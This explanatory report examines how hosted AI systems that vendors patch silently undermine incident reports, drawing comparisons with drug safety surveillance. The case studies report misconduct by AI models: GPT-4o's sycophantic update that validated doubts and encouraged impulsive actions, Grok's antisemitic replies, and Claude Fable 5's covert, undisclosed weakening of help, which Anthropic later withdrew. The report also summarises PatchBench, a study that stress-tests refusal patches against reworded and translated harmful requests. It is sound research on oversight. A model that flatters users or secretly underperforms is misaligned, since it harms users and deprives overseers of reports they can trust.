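# Incident Evidence from AI Systems That Are Patched as They Are Reported

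## What an incident report is, and why a changing system weakens it

An AI incident report is an account of an event in which an AI system caused or contributed to harm. Users, companies, journalists and researchers write these reports, and public databases and some regulators collect them, hoping to learn which harms recur and what to do about them. Drug regulators have gathered reports of suspected side effects in a similar way for about sixty years, looking for patterns and investigating the ones that stand out. Several recent proposals would have governments do the same for AI.

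These proposals have a problem that drug regulators seldom face. Most widely used AI assistants run on computers that the vendor controls, so the vendor can change the assistant at any time. The system that caused the harm may no longer exist by the time anyone investigates a report.

### Hosted systems and their versions

A hosted AI system is an AI product that runs on its vendor's servers. Users don't have their own copy, so when the vendor changes the system, it changes for all of them at once and none of them can go back to the old version.

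Several parts contribute to each answer. The central part is a model, whose weights are the numbers it acquired in training. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026), a tutorial on why AI systems behave inconsistently, describes a model surrounded by instructions, memory, tools and guardrails. The instructions usually include a system prompt, which is text the vendor places before every conversation. Filters may screen inputs and outputs, and routing software may choose which of several models handles a question. A version is the full configuration that produced an output: weights, system prompt, filters, routing, settings and tools.

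Any of these parts can change while the product's name stays the same. A patch is any change a vendor makes in response to a failure, whether it blocks one phrase or retrains the whole model. An undisclosed change is one the vendor makes to a running system without announcing it.

### Why the same question gets different answers

Outputs also vary when nobody has changed the system. A language model writes in tokens, each a word or a piece of one. At every step it computes a probability for each token it could write next, and the software usually picks one by a weighted random draw. Hydari and Iqbal describe a toy customer-service agent with four possible next moves. It looks up the order with probability 0.637, escalates the case with probability 0.202, asks a clarifying question with probability 0.142 and denies the request with probability 0.019. The agent would therefore deny the request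 in about one run in fifty, even with the same customer, message and version.

A setting called temperature controls how often the draw picks a token other than the likeliest one. In Hydari and Iqbal's example, halving the temperature reduces the chance of a denial to about one in a thousand. A vendor could therefore make a failure about twenty times rarer, or twenty times more common, by changing this setting without changing the model.

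Even at a temperature of zero, where the software always takes the likeliest token, the same prompt can produce different answers. Servers process many users' requests together in batches, and the size of the batch affects the order in which the hardware adds up numbers. Because computers round as they go, a different order can change the last digits of a sum. If two tokens are nearly tied, that change can reverse their ranking, and the rest of the answer then builds on a different token. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) describes this effect for prompts that a server handles alone or in a batch. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) found differences even when requests were sent one at a time, and traced them to caching, the reuse of computation from earlier text. It also cites a measurement in which test scores moved by up to 16.6 points when only the serving software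 changed.

It makes sense, then, to describe a failure by how often it occurs in a particular version of the system. A single answer, good or bad, does not show that the system has changed or that anybody has repaired it, so Hydari and Iqbal advise operators to measure such systems over many runs.

### Incidents, near misses, case reports and signals

An incident is an event in which an AI system caused or contributed to harm, and a near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not. If an assistant states a dangerous dose and a parent gives it to a child who then falls ill, that is an incident. If the parent notices the mistake and doesn't give the dose, it is a near miss, even though the assistant's output was the same.

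Definitions of an AI incident differ on whether harm must have occurred. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares the definitions now in use. The AI Incident Database, a public collection, accepts any "alleged harm or near harm event" that implicates an AI system. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, counts only events that led to harm, and the EU's AI Act takes a similar approach with its narrower category of "serious incident". California's law on frontier models, SB 53, includes one kind of event that need not have hurt anybody, in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk.

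Sidhu and colleagues also raise the unsettled question of whether a recurring failure is one incident or many. This matters a good deal for hosted systems, where one fault can reach thousands of people in an afternoon. A database that records such a fault once will make it look no bigger than a fault that reached a single person.

Two more terms come from drug safety. A case report is a record of one suspected harm, naming the person affected, the product, the event and the reporter. The suspicion may be wrong. A signal is information suggesting a possible new causal link between a product and a harm, strong enough to investigate. The EU's legal definition, in *Minimum requirements for the monitoring of data in the Eudravigilance database*, also covers a new aspect of a known link, and requires a likelihood sufficient "to justify verificatory action". A signal does not by itself mean that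 the medicine caused the event, as the European Medicines Agency's *Signal management* page explains.

### How drug-safety surveillance works

Modern drug surveillance grew out of the thalidomide disaster. Thalidomide was a sedative that doctors in more than fifty countries prescribed in the late 1950s, often to pregnant women with morning sickness. According to *An historical overview over Pharmacovigilance*, the Australian obstetrician William McBride wrote to *The Lancet* in 1961 about malformations he had observed in up to 20 percent of babies whose mothers took the drug, compared with the usual 1.5 percent. *Pharmacovigilance and bioethics* puts the number of affected infants at about 12,000, of whom 40 percent died. Testing before sale had not exposed the danger, and no organised system existed to collect doctors' observations afterwards. In 1962 the United States required drug companies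 to report adverse reactions, and in 1968 the World Health Organization started an international monitoring programme with ten member countries, as *WHODrug* recounts.

When a doctor, patient or drug company suspects a problem, they send a case report to the regulator, which stores it in a central database. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has processed about 6 million reports a year across the products it regulates, and in 2026 it began merging seven databases into one. The World Health Organization's global database held over 40 million reports at the end of 2024, according to the resource profile *VigiBase*. The European Medicines Agency's *2025 Annual Report on EudraVigilance* (2026) counts 31.2 million reports on 17.9 million cases in the EU's database. There are more reports than cases because reporters can follow up on a case several times.

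Next, analysts search the database for signals. In Europe they screen statistical summaries for each substance every one, three or six months. In 2025 the agency's staff reviewed 1,201 potential signals in detail, and its safety committee assessed 60 confirmed signals. Of those 60, 27 came through national regulators, so not all of them came from the 1,201. For 26 of the 60, the committee recommended new wording in the information that doctors and patients read. It judged routine monitoring sufficient for 12, sent one to a formal review and was still evaluating the other 21 when the year ended. The usual remedy is thus a better warning. Regulators can also take the drastic step of withdrawing a drug from the market, which is how thalidomide's use in pregnancy ended.

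Incident reporting is attractive for AI because regulators don't have to guess in advance what will go wrong. *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns* (Gailmard, Spence and colleagues, 2025) makes this case for a government-run system in which developers must report a narrow set of severe events and everyone else can report voluntarily. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) recommends much the same mixture. The two works share several contributors, so their agreement is weaker support than it looks. The argument is still reasonable, since no reporting form listed thalidomide's effects before McBride noticed them.

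### A fixed product and a changing one

The comparison between drugs and hosted AI systems fails mainly because a drug keeps its composition between the report and the investigation, while a hosted AI system may change. Thalidomide, for example, was the same compound in 1973 as in 1961. When a retrospective study in 1973 found the link between the drug and the malformations, its readers did not have to ask whether the mothers had taken a different version.

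Drugs can change too. Manufacturers sometimes alter a formulation and individual batches go wrong, which is one reason packs carry batch numbers. The European Commission's reporting template for AI incidents, as Sidhu and colleagues describe it, similarly asks for a serial or batch number and for software versions. But a member of the public who gets a bad answer from a chatbot will rarely have these details. The screen shows a product name, and the filters and system prompt behind that name may have changed earlier that day.

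Three questions then become hard: did it happen, does it still happen, and how often did it happen?

It can be hard to confirm that a reported chatbot failure happened at all. Doctors may argue over what caused a patient's rash, but they can examine both the rash and the tablet. A chatbot failure is a piece of text, and outside the vendor's own records the only trace of it may be a screenshot or somebody's memory. The obvious check is to ask the system again. If it now gives a harmless answer, an outsider can't tell whether the vendor has repaired the fault or blocked only that wording, whether the failure is rare and didn't come up on this try, or whether the reporter invented it.

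Drug regulators often don't need to ask whether a reported harm still occurs. A tablet that harmed people last month will keep harming people until somebody stops selling it or changes how doctors use it, so an old report is still useful as a warning. An old report about a hosted system may describe a failure that no longer occurs, or one that now occurs only when the prompt is worded differently. An update can also introduce a failure that no earlier version had, and a long clean record is then very weak evidence of safety. Screening reports every one to six months suits a product that doesn't change, but a hosted system could go through many versions between two screenings.

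To work out how often a question led to a harmful answer, an investigator needs the number of harmful answers and the number of times people asked the question, both for the same version of the system. Drug regulators also lack complete counts, since many people never report their side effects, but sales and prescriptions give them some idea of how many people took the medicine. For a hosted system, the vendor holds the usage figures, and even those can mislead if they cover more than one version. If the version changed in the middle of March, the total for March may include many conversations in which the harmful answer could not have occurred.

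### An invented example

In an invented case, parents often ask a popular hosted assistant how much of a certain liquid medicine to give a child of a certain weight. Most of them use nearly the same words. On average, the assistant gives a dose that is far too high in 1 of every 200 answers, and the right dose otherwise. Each answer is generated independently, so the chance of an error doesn't depend on who asks or when.

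Over a few weeks, thirty people report a wrong dose. Without telling anyone, the vendor responds by adding a filter that recognises the common wording of the question and replies with a fixed line about asking a pharmacist. The model behind the filter is unchanged, and a parent who phrases the question differently still gets the wrong dose 1 time in 200.

Suppose a regulator wants to check the reports. If its staff had asked the question once before the patch, they would have had a 99.5 percent chance of getting a correct answer. If they had asked it 100 times, they would still have had a 61 percent chance of seeing nothing wrong (0.995^100 ≈ 0.61). After the patch, they will get a sensible suggestion to ask a pharmacist every time they use the reported wording. A careful tester could easily conclude that the thirty parents were mistaken.

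The thirty reports also don't show how large the problem was. If everyone who received an answer with a wrong dose reported it, there were thirty wrong answers, which at an error rate of 1 in 200 means users asked the question about 6,000 times. If only one in a hundred reported it, there were about 3,000 wrong answers in some 600,000 attempts, and roughly 2,970 of them went unreported.

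## How vendors change a running AI system

In the invented example, the vendor responded to thirty reports of a wrong dose by putting a filter in front of the model. It could also have added a sentence to the system prompt, sent medical questions to a different model, switched off dosage answers, trained the model further or replaced it. These options differ in how quickly a vendor can use them, how many conversations they affect, what a user notices and what an investigator can find out afterwards.

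Fixes also differ in how much of the fault they remove. A narrow fix, like the filter in the example, stops the reported wording or case but leaves the underlying fault in place. A general fix removes the fault across rewordings and similar cases.

### Blocklists and filters

The simplest patch is a blocklist of words or phrases. When a user's message contains one of them, the software gives a fixed reply or none, and the model never receives the message. A vendor can also use a classifier, a model trained to recognise a kind of content, which can catch wordings that nobody thought to list. Blocklists and classifiers can each screen users' questions or the model's answers.

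A vendor can add a filter very quickly because doing so doesn't require changing the model. The GDELT Project, a research group that monitors world news, has often reported biased outputs to AI companies. The group recalls in *How Evolving Guardrails & RLHF Is Creating False Confidence In LLM Safety* that companies corrected some of these faults within minutes or hours, sometimes by excluding a whole category of content until they could improve the model. It gives no counts, so its account shows that fixes can be this fast but not how often they are.

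Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above search results, show how little an outsider can learn from a fix like this. In January 2026 *The Guardian* reported that the summaries gave normal ranges for liver blood tests without allowing for age, sex, ethnicity or nationality, so a sick person might mistake a worrying result for a healthy one. Google removed the summaries for the exact searches in question. According to TechBriefly (2026), the newspaper then tried "lft reference range" (LFT stands for liver function test) and still got a summary. A few hours after the story came out, TechCrunch journalists tried the variations again and got no summaries.

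Google may have added more phrases to a list, or it may have changed how the system handles medical searches generally. Either way, a person who repeats the search gets an ordinary page of results with no sign that a misleading summary ever appeared. According to IBTimes UK's *Google AI Health Overviews May Fail Patients When Medical Advice Matters Most* (2026), Google told reporters that it does not comment on individual removals. Google's own engineers can find out more, because a vendor can switch off a filter internally and see what the system still produces without it.

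### The system prompt

A system prompt is ordinary text, so a vendor can edit it in minutes, and the edit applies to every conversation that uses the prompt. Users do not see the edit unless the vendor publishes the text. One added sentence can affect topics that its author did not consider.

Grok, the chatbot Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, went wrong in this way three times in 2025. In February an employee instructed it to ignore sources that mentioned Musk or Donald Trump spreading misinformation. xAI withdrew the instruction after users began pointing it out, according to the news report *xAI blames Grok’s obsession with white genocide on an ‘unauthorized modification’*.

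At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, somebody at xAI got around the company's review process and changed the prompt again. Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions, including one about why business software is hard to replace. In a statement reprinted by VentureBeat, xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts from then on and to set up a round-the-clock monitoring team.

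Less than two months later, on the night of 7 July, an update to other code brought back outdated instructions. Grok posted antisemitic replies and called itself "MechaHitler", and the update stayed live for 16 hours before xAI disabled the bot. The company tested the instructions separately and traced the behaviour to three lines, which Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reproduces. One instructed Grok to reply to posts "just like a human" and keep them engaging. xAI could run this test because it still had the old instructions and a system to try them on. An outsider who questioned Grok a week later would have been using a version without those lines.

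The same month, xAI edited the system prompt to repair a fault in its newer model, Grok 4. The model has no surname, so when users asked for one it searched the internet, found jokes about the July episode and sometimes answered "MechaHitler". xAI added an instruction not to trust outside sources on questions about Grok's own identity, behaviour or preferences, and to avoid searching in such cases. It later added the words "even when asked". The fix is narrow because it doesn't stop Grok from taking internet jokes seriously on other subjects. But xAI published both edits, so the programmer and blogger Willison (2025) could link to the exact wording, and anyone investigating the surname failure can find out what changed.

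### Routing to another model

A vendor can also leave a model unchanged and route some messages to a different one. It can route a single message, every message about a topic, or everything from one account. Unless the vendor adds a notice, the user still sees the name of the product or model they chose.

In September 2025, ChatGPT users noticed that another model sometimes took over mid-conversation. Nick Turley, who runs ChatGPT at OpenAI, confirmed that the company was testing a router for sensitive and emotional topics. The Decoder reported that OpenAI had described such routing earlier that month, but only for people in acute distress. The router switched models message by message without notifying users, who could learn of a switch only by asking ChatGPT which model was active. TechRadar's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers* added that users couldn't turn the routing off.

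A better-documented case dates from February 2026, when OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, was rerouting requests that looked like possible cyberattack work from the new GPT-5.3-Codex to the older GPT-5.2. On 12 February, a paying user noticed that the agent had become slower and felt different, turned on detailed logging, and saw GPT-5.2 named as the model that had answered. The user posted the log in a forum thread, *GPT-5.3-Codex being silently routed to GPT-5.2?* (2026). According to a statement quoted in another thread, *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*, OpenAI planned to add notifications about the rerouting, which implies that users were not yet getting any.

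The notices existed by the end of April. *Codex CLI Cyber Safety* (Vaughan, 2026) describes a message in the product and a log field that names the model. It also explains that repeated flags can lead OpenAI to reroute all requests from an account, and that legitimate programming often triggers the classifier. Two people could therefore send the same request to the same product on the same day and get answers from different models. If the user in February had reported a harmful answer without checking the log, they would have attributed it to the wrong model.

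A single answer may come from several models. Jiaxuan You, a computer scientist who studies routing, told Fortune (2025) that he believed GPT-5's router sometimes split one query between models, though he could not confirm it.

Announcing a model switch in advance helps, but customers' logs can still name the wrong model. In September 2026 DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, said it would soon answer all requests for its V4 Pro model with the cheaper V4.1 Flash. The AI Downside's *DeepSeek Is Retiring V4 Pro and Routing You to Flash* (2026) points out that software requesting "deepseek-v4-pro" would keep working without code changes. Customers who log only the name they requested will therefore record the wrong model from the day of the switch.

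### Product settings

Settings control who can use a feature, which tools the model has and how long it may work on an answer. A vendor can change them as quickly as it can change a system prompt, and often changes them in one app but not another.

In early January 2026, people were using Grok to undress women and children in photographs. On 9 January, xAI began requiring a paid subscription to make images through Grok on X, while the standalone Grok app still made them without one, according to Bloomberg's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026). Five days later, xAI announced that it had stopped the Grok account on X from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing.

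After xAI curbed Grok's public output on X, nine Reuters reporters uploaded photographs of themselves to the chatbot and asked for sexualised versions. Grok complied with 45 of 55 requests between 14 and 16 January, according to the Ukrainian technology site dev.ua. On 3 February, Reuters' *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026) reported that the chatbot was still producing such images, even after reporters warned it that the people shown did not consent. Testers might therefore have concluded that xAI had solved the problem or done nothing, depending on whether they tried only the public account or only the chatbot.

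### Fine-tuning and new weights

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on selected examples. It changes the weights, so it can remove a fault across many wordings of a request, but it can also alter behaviour on unrelated subjects. It is slower than the other options because the vendor has to collect examples, train and test. Once the new weights are ready, though, the vendor can release them to hundreds of millions of people in about a day.

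OpenAI changed ChatGPT's main model, GPT-4o, twice within a week in April 2025. On 25 April it released an update that made the model more sycophantic, meaning too eager to please. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) acknowledges that the model had validated doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. The company started restoring an earlier version on 28 April, which took about 24 hours, according to Constellation Research's *OpenAI delivers postmortem on GPT-4o's sycophancy*. The Decoder (2025) reported that free users got the earlier version overnight and paying users got it later on 29 April. For part of that day, two people using GPT-4o could have been talking to models with different weights.

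The name GPT‑4o had already covered several models. Willison, in a commentary titled *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* (2025), noted that ChatGPT's GPT‑4o had received five major updates since its launch. After the rollback, OpenAI also planned changes to its training methods, system prompts and guardrails, which it lists in its own *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. When a vendor changes several parts at once, an outsider who sees improved behaviour can't tell which change was responsible, or whether the improvement will last if the vendor later undoes one of them.

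A vendor can also replace a model with a new one. When OpenAI introduced GPT-5 in August 2025, ordinary ChatGPT users lost the older models as soon as their accounts received it, and their old conversations reopened in GPT-5. After complaints, OpenAI brought GPT-4o back for paying users (Willison, 2025). Until then, a user who asked a follow-up question about a harmful GPT-4o answer would get a reply from GPT-5, which had not produced that answer. To test the original model, an investigator needs a preserved version, which is a stored copy that can still run.

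### How far a patch reaches

Computer security distinguishes blocking one exploit, a narrow fix, from removing the underlying vulnerability, a general one. In 2023 researchers found a way to make ChatGPT reveal passages from its training data, including people's contact details. They called their method of attack the exploit and the model's memorisation of the text the vulnerability. They argued that blocking their method would be fairly easy, but that the model would still hold the text and somebody else might find another way to extract it.

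The GDELT researchers describe the same pattern in how companies responded to their reports. A company would fix the exact issue they had raised, but changing a few words would often bring it back. They also found that later updates undid earlier fixes, so a bias could fade over several weeks and then return worse than before.

Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues (2026), in *PatchBench*, measured this more systematically. They gave 15,314 harmful requests from public collections to eight open models, which anyone can download and modify. For each model, they used automatic screening and then their own judgement to pick the 50 clearest failures, in which the model gave usable help with something harmful, such as making a weapon or breaking into a computer.

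They then used a language model to write 29 related prompts for each failure. Nineteen asked for the same harmful help in another form: ten paraphrases, translations into French and Spanish, and versions with different punctuation, capitals or spelling. The other ten were harmless. Five kept the structure of the original request but asked for something innocent, and five used its alarming words in an innocent question. A good patch would make the model refuse the original and its 19 variants while still answering the ten harmless prompts.

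The researchers tested four patches on four of the models. All four patches use activation steering, in which software adjusts the numbers inside a model while it is writing, to push it towards refusing. The weights stay the same. The patch called AST pushes on every prompt, and CAST pushes only when the model's internal activity resembles its activity on harmful prompts. AdaSteer and AlphaSteer vary the push from one prompt to the next. The averages over the four models were:

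| Patch | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless prompts not refused |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.4% | 98.4% |
| CAST | 72.5% | 80.3% |
| AlphaSteer | 79.8% | 89.7% |
| AdaSteer | 85.3% | 83.1% |
| AST | 90.2% | 51.5% |

Every patch left some harmful variants working, and the patch that blocked most of them also blocked nearly half of the harmless prompts. With AST, Google's Gemma 3 4B model refused about 72 percent of the harmless prompts. A general test of ability can miss damage like this. CAST lowered a Meta Llama model's score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, by only 0.07 points, but it lowered the share of harmless prompts the model answered by 26.3 points.

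The first row of the table shows that models with no patch still refused about 30 percent of the harmful prompts, even though each set started from a confirmed failure. So if a tester rewords a reported question and gets a refusal, the vendor may not have changed anything. To find out, the tester has to try many rewordings, as well as harmless questions that resemble the reported one. If the system starts refusing harmless questions on the same subject, the vendor has probably added a broad block.

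These figures don't measure the patches that OpenAI, Google or Anthropic use. The four main test models were small, although the same trade-off appeared on a much larger one, Llama 4 Scout. The researchers also built every patch except AST from more than a thousand harmful prompts, so a similar patch built from one reported wording might work on fewer variants. The benchmark counts refusals, which suits a request for a weapon, but a general fix for the dosage fault would have to give parents the right dose for their child.

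### The Claude Code episode

Vendors also change their systems to save time or money, and those changes can cause failures. Some changes are accidental. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) cites server bugs at Anthropic in 2025 that went undetected for weeks and, at their peak, affected 16 percent of requests to one of its models. In March and April 2026, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, complained that it had got worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three separate product changes, which were meant to make the agent faster, cheaper or less wordy, not to patch a reported harmful output.

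On 4 March Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort, which governs how long the model thinks, from high to medium. At high effort the model sometimes thought for so long that the program seemed to have frozen, and internal tests had shown only slightly weaker results at medium. A message in the program explained the change. Users soon complained that Claude Code seemed less intelligent, but most kept the new default even though they could switch back. Anthropic reversed the change on 7 April.

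The next change, on 26 March, applied to sessions that people resumed after more than an hour. Claude's reasoning normally stays in the conversation, so it can refer back to why it made an edit. To make resuming faster and cheaper, Anthropic meant to clear the old reasoning once, when the user came back. Because of a bug, the software cleared it again at every turn for the rest of the session. Claude became forgetful and repetitive and used its tools oddly. Anthropic believes the bug also made people reach their usage limits sooner. It fixed the bug on 10 April.

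On 16 April, the day it launched Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic added a line to the system prompt to make the new model less wordy. The line limited text between tool calls to 25 words and final answers to 100 words unless the task needed more. Weeks of internal testing had shown no harm. During the investigation, engineers used a broader set of tests and removed lines from the prompt to measure the effect of each one. One test showed a 3 percent drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic withdrew the line on 20 April.

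The first two changes affected the models Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, and the last one also affected Opus 4.7. The changes reached people using Claude Code, Claude Cowork and Anthropic's toolkit for building agents. Customers who connected their own software directly to the models were unaffected, so they could have tested the same model in the same week and found nothing wrong.

Anthropic began investigating in early March, but at first it couldn't distinguish the complaints from normal variation in user feedback. Neither internal use nor its tests reproduced the problems. The reasoning bug appeared only in sessions that had sat idle for an hour. An unrelated experiment on Anthropic's internal servers made it harder to reproduce, and a separate change to how the program displayed reasoning hid it in most sessions, even when staff tested the public build. Finding the cause took more than a week.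 The company has since said more of its staff will use the exact build customers use, and it will run a broad set of tests on every change to the system prompt.

Given these dates, an honest report could easily have failed a check. A person using Opus 4.6 between 4 March and 20 April could have encountered five different combinations of these changes, all under the same model name. None of the three changes was active from 10 to 16 April, so if a user had complained about forgetfulness on 9 April and an outside investigator had tried to reproduce it on 12 April, the investigator would have found the system working normally. Anthropic had the code, the release history and the complaints, and still needed weeks to work out what had happened.

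### The case for and against quiet patching

Vendors have good reasons to patch a hosted system quickly and announce the fix later. Writing the announcement first leaves users exposed for longer. Attackers can also learn from an early announcement what to try. This is especially dangerous when the fix is narrow, because a different wording can still trigger the fault.

The technical document released with Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 disclosed that the model would deliberately give weaker help with building advanced AI systems, without telling the user. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) quotes the passage, which lists altered prompts, steering and a light form of fine-tuning as possible methods. Anthropic expected the safeguard to affect about 0.03 percent of traffic. In June 2026, it explained that a visible safeguard takes time to build because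 people can probe it for weaknesses, so it has to be robust. Anthropic said an invisible safeguard could be narrower and released sooner, with few false alarms.

Researchers objected strongly, arguing that a tool should either do what a person asks or tell them that it won't (Goldman, 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*). Within about a day of the release, Anthropic said it had made "the wrong tradeoff". It would now send flagged requests to an older model and notify the user every time, according to the company's statement in Willison (2026), *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*. Hidden safeguards also make incident reports harder to interpret, because a user who gets a poor answer can't tell whether the model made a mistake or the vendor weakened it on purpose, and neither can anyone who reads the report.

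Unannounced patches also discredit earlier reports. The GDELT researchers observed that when users can't reproduce a failure others have described, they tend to assume it was a random error. The people who reported it then seem careless, and nobody looks for the wider fault.

The need for speed justifies silence only while the vendor is working on the fix. The GDELT researchers themselves sometimes agree to delay publishing a serious finding until the company has dealt with it. Vendors can also explain themselves soon afterwards. OpenAI published its detailed account of the sycophantic update four days after it began the rollback. xAI took about three days after the July failure, and Anthropic took about three days after the last Claude Code repair. All three accounts followed public complaints, so they are evidence of what a vendor can do under pressure, but they are little evidence of what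 happens with patches that nobody outside the company noticed.

Vendors may still have good reason to keep some details secret for longer, especially after a narrow fix. The vendor in the dosage example could announce that it had changed how the assistant answers questions about children's medicine and give the date, but keep the filter's exact rules private until it had repaired the model. The thirty parents would then know why the answer had changed, and an attacker would learn little more than a few test questions would have revealed.

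## Which failures are reported and which reports are false

To report a wrong answer, each of the thirty parents in the dosage example had to notice that the dose was too high, connect it with the assistant and decide to tell somebody. A parent who trusted the answer and blamed the child's illness on a virus would have reported nothing. Cases drop out at each step, so investigators see a small and biased sample of what went wrong. Some reports are also false, and a vendor's patches can make them hard to distinguish from true ones.

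### How failures drop out

Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, list six filters between a failure and a public database. The harm has to be detectable, somebody has to recognise it as an AI failure, and a record of it has to survive. The record then has to reach a person who will report it, the database has to pick up that report, and the report has to fit the database's definition of an incident. If half of the cases that reached each filter got through, only one in 64 would end up in the database. Nobody knows the true proportions, which surely differ from one kind of harm to another.

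The failures most likely to be reported are sudden, dramatic and obviously caused by AI, and they have an English-speaking victim with the means to complain. One example is an American chatbot whose shocking answer goes viral and draws a statement from the company. At the other extreme, Mengesha and colleagues imagine a credit-scoring model in a country where English isn't the main language. The model gives lower scores to people in certain postcodes, nobody can afford to sue, no journalist covers it, and the lender eventually replaces the system before anyone has described the pattern.

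They also compared the databases with an estimate of how often a chatbot encourages suicidal thoughts or self-harm, or fails to discourage them, when a user comes to it for support. They estimated that about 4 million such conversations took place in the United States in 2025, extrapolating mainly from figures OpenAI published about ChatGPT. The AI Incident Database had 12 matching entries for that year. Six described individual people, three described safety tests, and three were general accounts covering many cases. The estimate is shaky, and a bad answer doesn't always hurt the person who reads it. But even if the estimate were ten times too high, the database would have included almost none of these conversations.

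### Noticing a harm and blaming the right cause

Doctors often miss the connection between a drug and a harm, although they are trained to look for it. In a survey described in *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions in Finland*, 55 health professionals had never reported a reaction, and 43 of them said they would have reported one if they had recognised it. People tend to describe their own conduct favourably, but the answers suggest that many reactions go unreported because no one recognises them.

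A harm that is already common is especially easy to miss. Rofecoxib, a painkiller for arthritis, raised the risk of heart attacks, but many of its patients already had a high risk, so a heart attack gave their doctors little reason to suspect the drug. *Can Electronic Health Records Databases Complement Spontaneous Reporting System Databases?* finds that health records and insurance claims from several European databases would have revealed the link in 2000 or 2001, about four years before it emerged from the World Health Organization's collection of case reports. AI incident data probably misses common harms too. People will notice a chatbot that tells somebody to eat glue, but they mostly won't notice one that makes an anxious person slightly more anxious or a tax return slightly wrong.

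An undisclosed change makes failures even harder to attribute. In February 2011 the formulation of Eltroxin changed in Israel, where the thyroid medicine had been sold since 1981. Patients began to show signs of overactive and underactive thyroids. According to *Pharmacovigilance in Israel*, health professionals didn't know about the new formulation, so they didn't connect the symptoms with it. Similar changes in Denmark in 2006 and New Zealand in 2007 had already led to hundreds of reports, but the company had not properly passed that information on to Israel's health ministry. This was a scandal that led to an official inquiry, but users of hosted AI systems are in the same position most of the time, because they aren't told when the system changes.

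### How many people report

Even people who recognise a drug reaction usually don't report it. Hazell and Shakir (2006), in *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions*, gathered 37 studies from 12 countries. Each study used an intensive method to find the reactions that had occurred, then checked how many had reached the official reporting system. In the median study, 94 percent of reactions had gone unreported, and the middle half of the studies ranged from 82 to 98 percent.

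That range matters more than the median when correcting a count. If 94 percent of cases go unreported, thirty reports represent about 500 cases. At 82 percent they represent about 170, and at 98 percent, 1,500. An investigator who multiplied by a single standard factor could easily be wrong by a factor of three in either direction, even for drugs, which researchers have studied for decades.

Even serious drug reactions often go unreported. Across 19 studies of specific serious reactions to specific drugs, Hazell and Shakir found that a median of 85 percent went unreported. Toxic epidermal necrolysis, in which large areas of skin come away from the body, is hard for a doctor to miss. Yet *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* reports that only 4 percent of 674 episodes in Canada over six years reached the national monitoring programme. The same review cites an Australian hospital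 where staff had reported 71.6 percent of severe skin reactions, so reporting rates depend a good deal on the institution.

These percentages show that a low number of reports is weak evidence of safety, even when the harm is severe and the witnesses are professionals, but the figures themselves don't transfer to chatbots. A chatbot user who spots a wrong answer can just ask again, and such near misses probably leave no trace outside the vendor's logs.

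### How the public databases gather cases

The AI Incident Database and the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor both depend mainly on news stories. The AI Incident Database takes submissions from volunteers, most of whom send in articles they have read. By mid-2026 it had received 5,866 submissions, 84 percent of them from 123 named contributors. Editors decide which submissions describe an incident and which describe the same one. The database's incident numbers had reached 1618 by the end of July 2026 (Atherton, 2026, *AI Incident Roundup*).

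The database has so few contributors that one person's curiosity can change its statistics. Atherton, who edits it, noticed reports of AI-generated videos around an election in Kosovo and searched back through the local press. As a result, the 148 incidents added between May and July include a cluster from Kosovo. Atherton warns readers not to treat such clusters as a measure of how often harm occurs. The search also shows that a database can miss many incidents in a country until somebody looks for them.

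In the OECD's automated monitor, a news service that processes over 150,000 articles a day groups stories about the same event, and language models sort the AI-related events into incidents, hazards (events that could plausibly lead to harm) and everything else. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* warns that the OECD does not independently verify the stories, and that an article published more than four days after an event is likely to become a separate entry, which inflates the count for any event that stays in the news.

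By 10 November 2026 the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* had about 18,935 entries. Entries from that day include a forecast that AI could cost Germany 800,000 jobs over 15 years, and Microsoft's lobbying against a proposed ban on Chinese data-centre components. The monitor classes both as hazards, though neither is a failure of a particular system. In 2025 Mengesha and colleagues searched the monitor for the self-harm failure and found 77 matching entries. After they removed duplicates and general articles, three individual cases remained.

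The OECD describes its monitor as a record of media discourse, and its paper *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* sensibly uses it to study how coverage moves from one theme to another. People go wrong when they read the counts as a measure of danger, and news coverage can encourage this mistake. Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026) report in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* that the AI Incident Database published an informal blog post about deepfake fraud, and four days later *The Guardian* ran a headline attributing the finding to a "study".

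Self-driving cars offer a rare chance to check news-based counts against better data, because California requires companies testing them to report every collision. Abraham and colleagues compared those reports with the AI Incident Database month by month from 2019 to early 2025. The two series were only weakly correlated (0.123, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation). Shifting one series by up to six months to allow for slow reporting didn't produce a significant correlation either. The database had no incidents in 54 percent of months, while companies reported as many as 22 collisions in a month. Some of this is unsurprising, since minor bumps aren't news. But the database also missed changes in the collision figures in early 2020, late 2021 and mid-2023 that a regulator would want to know about.

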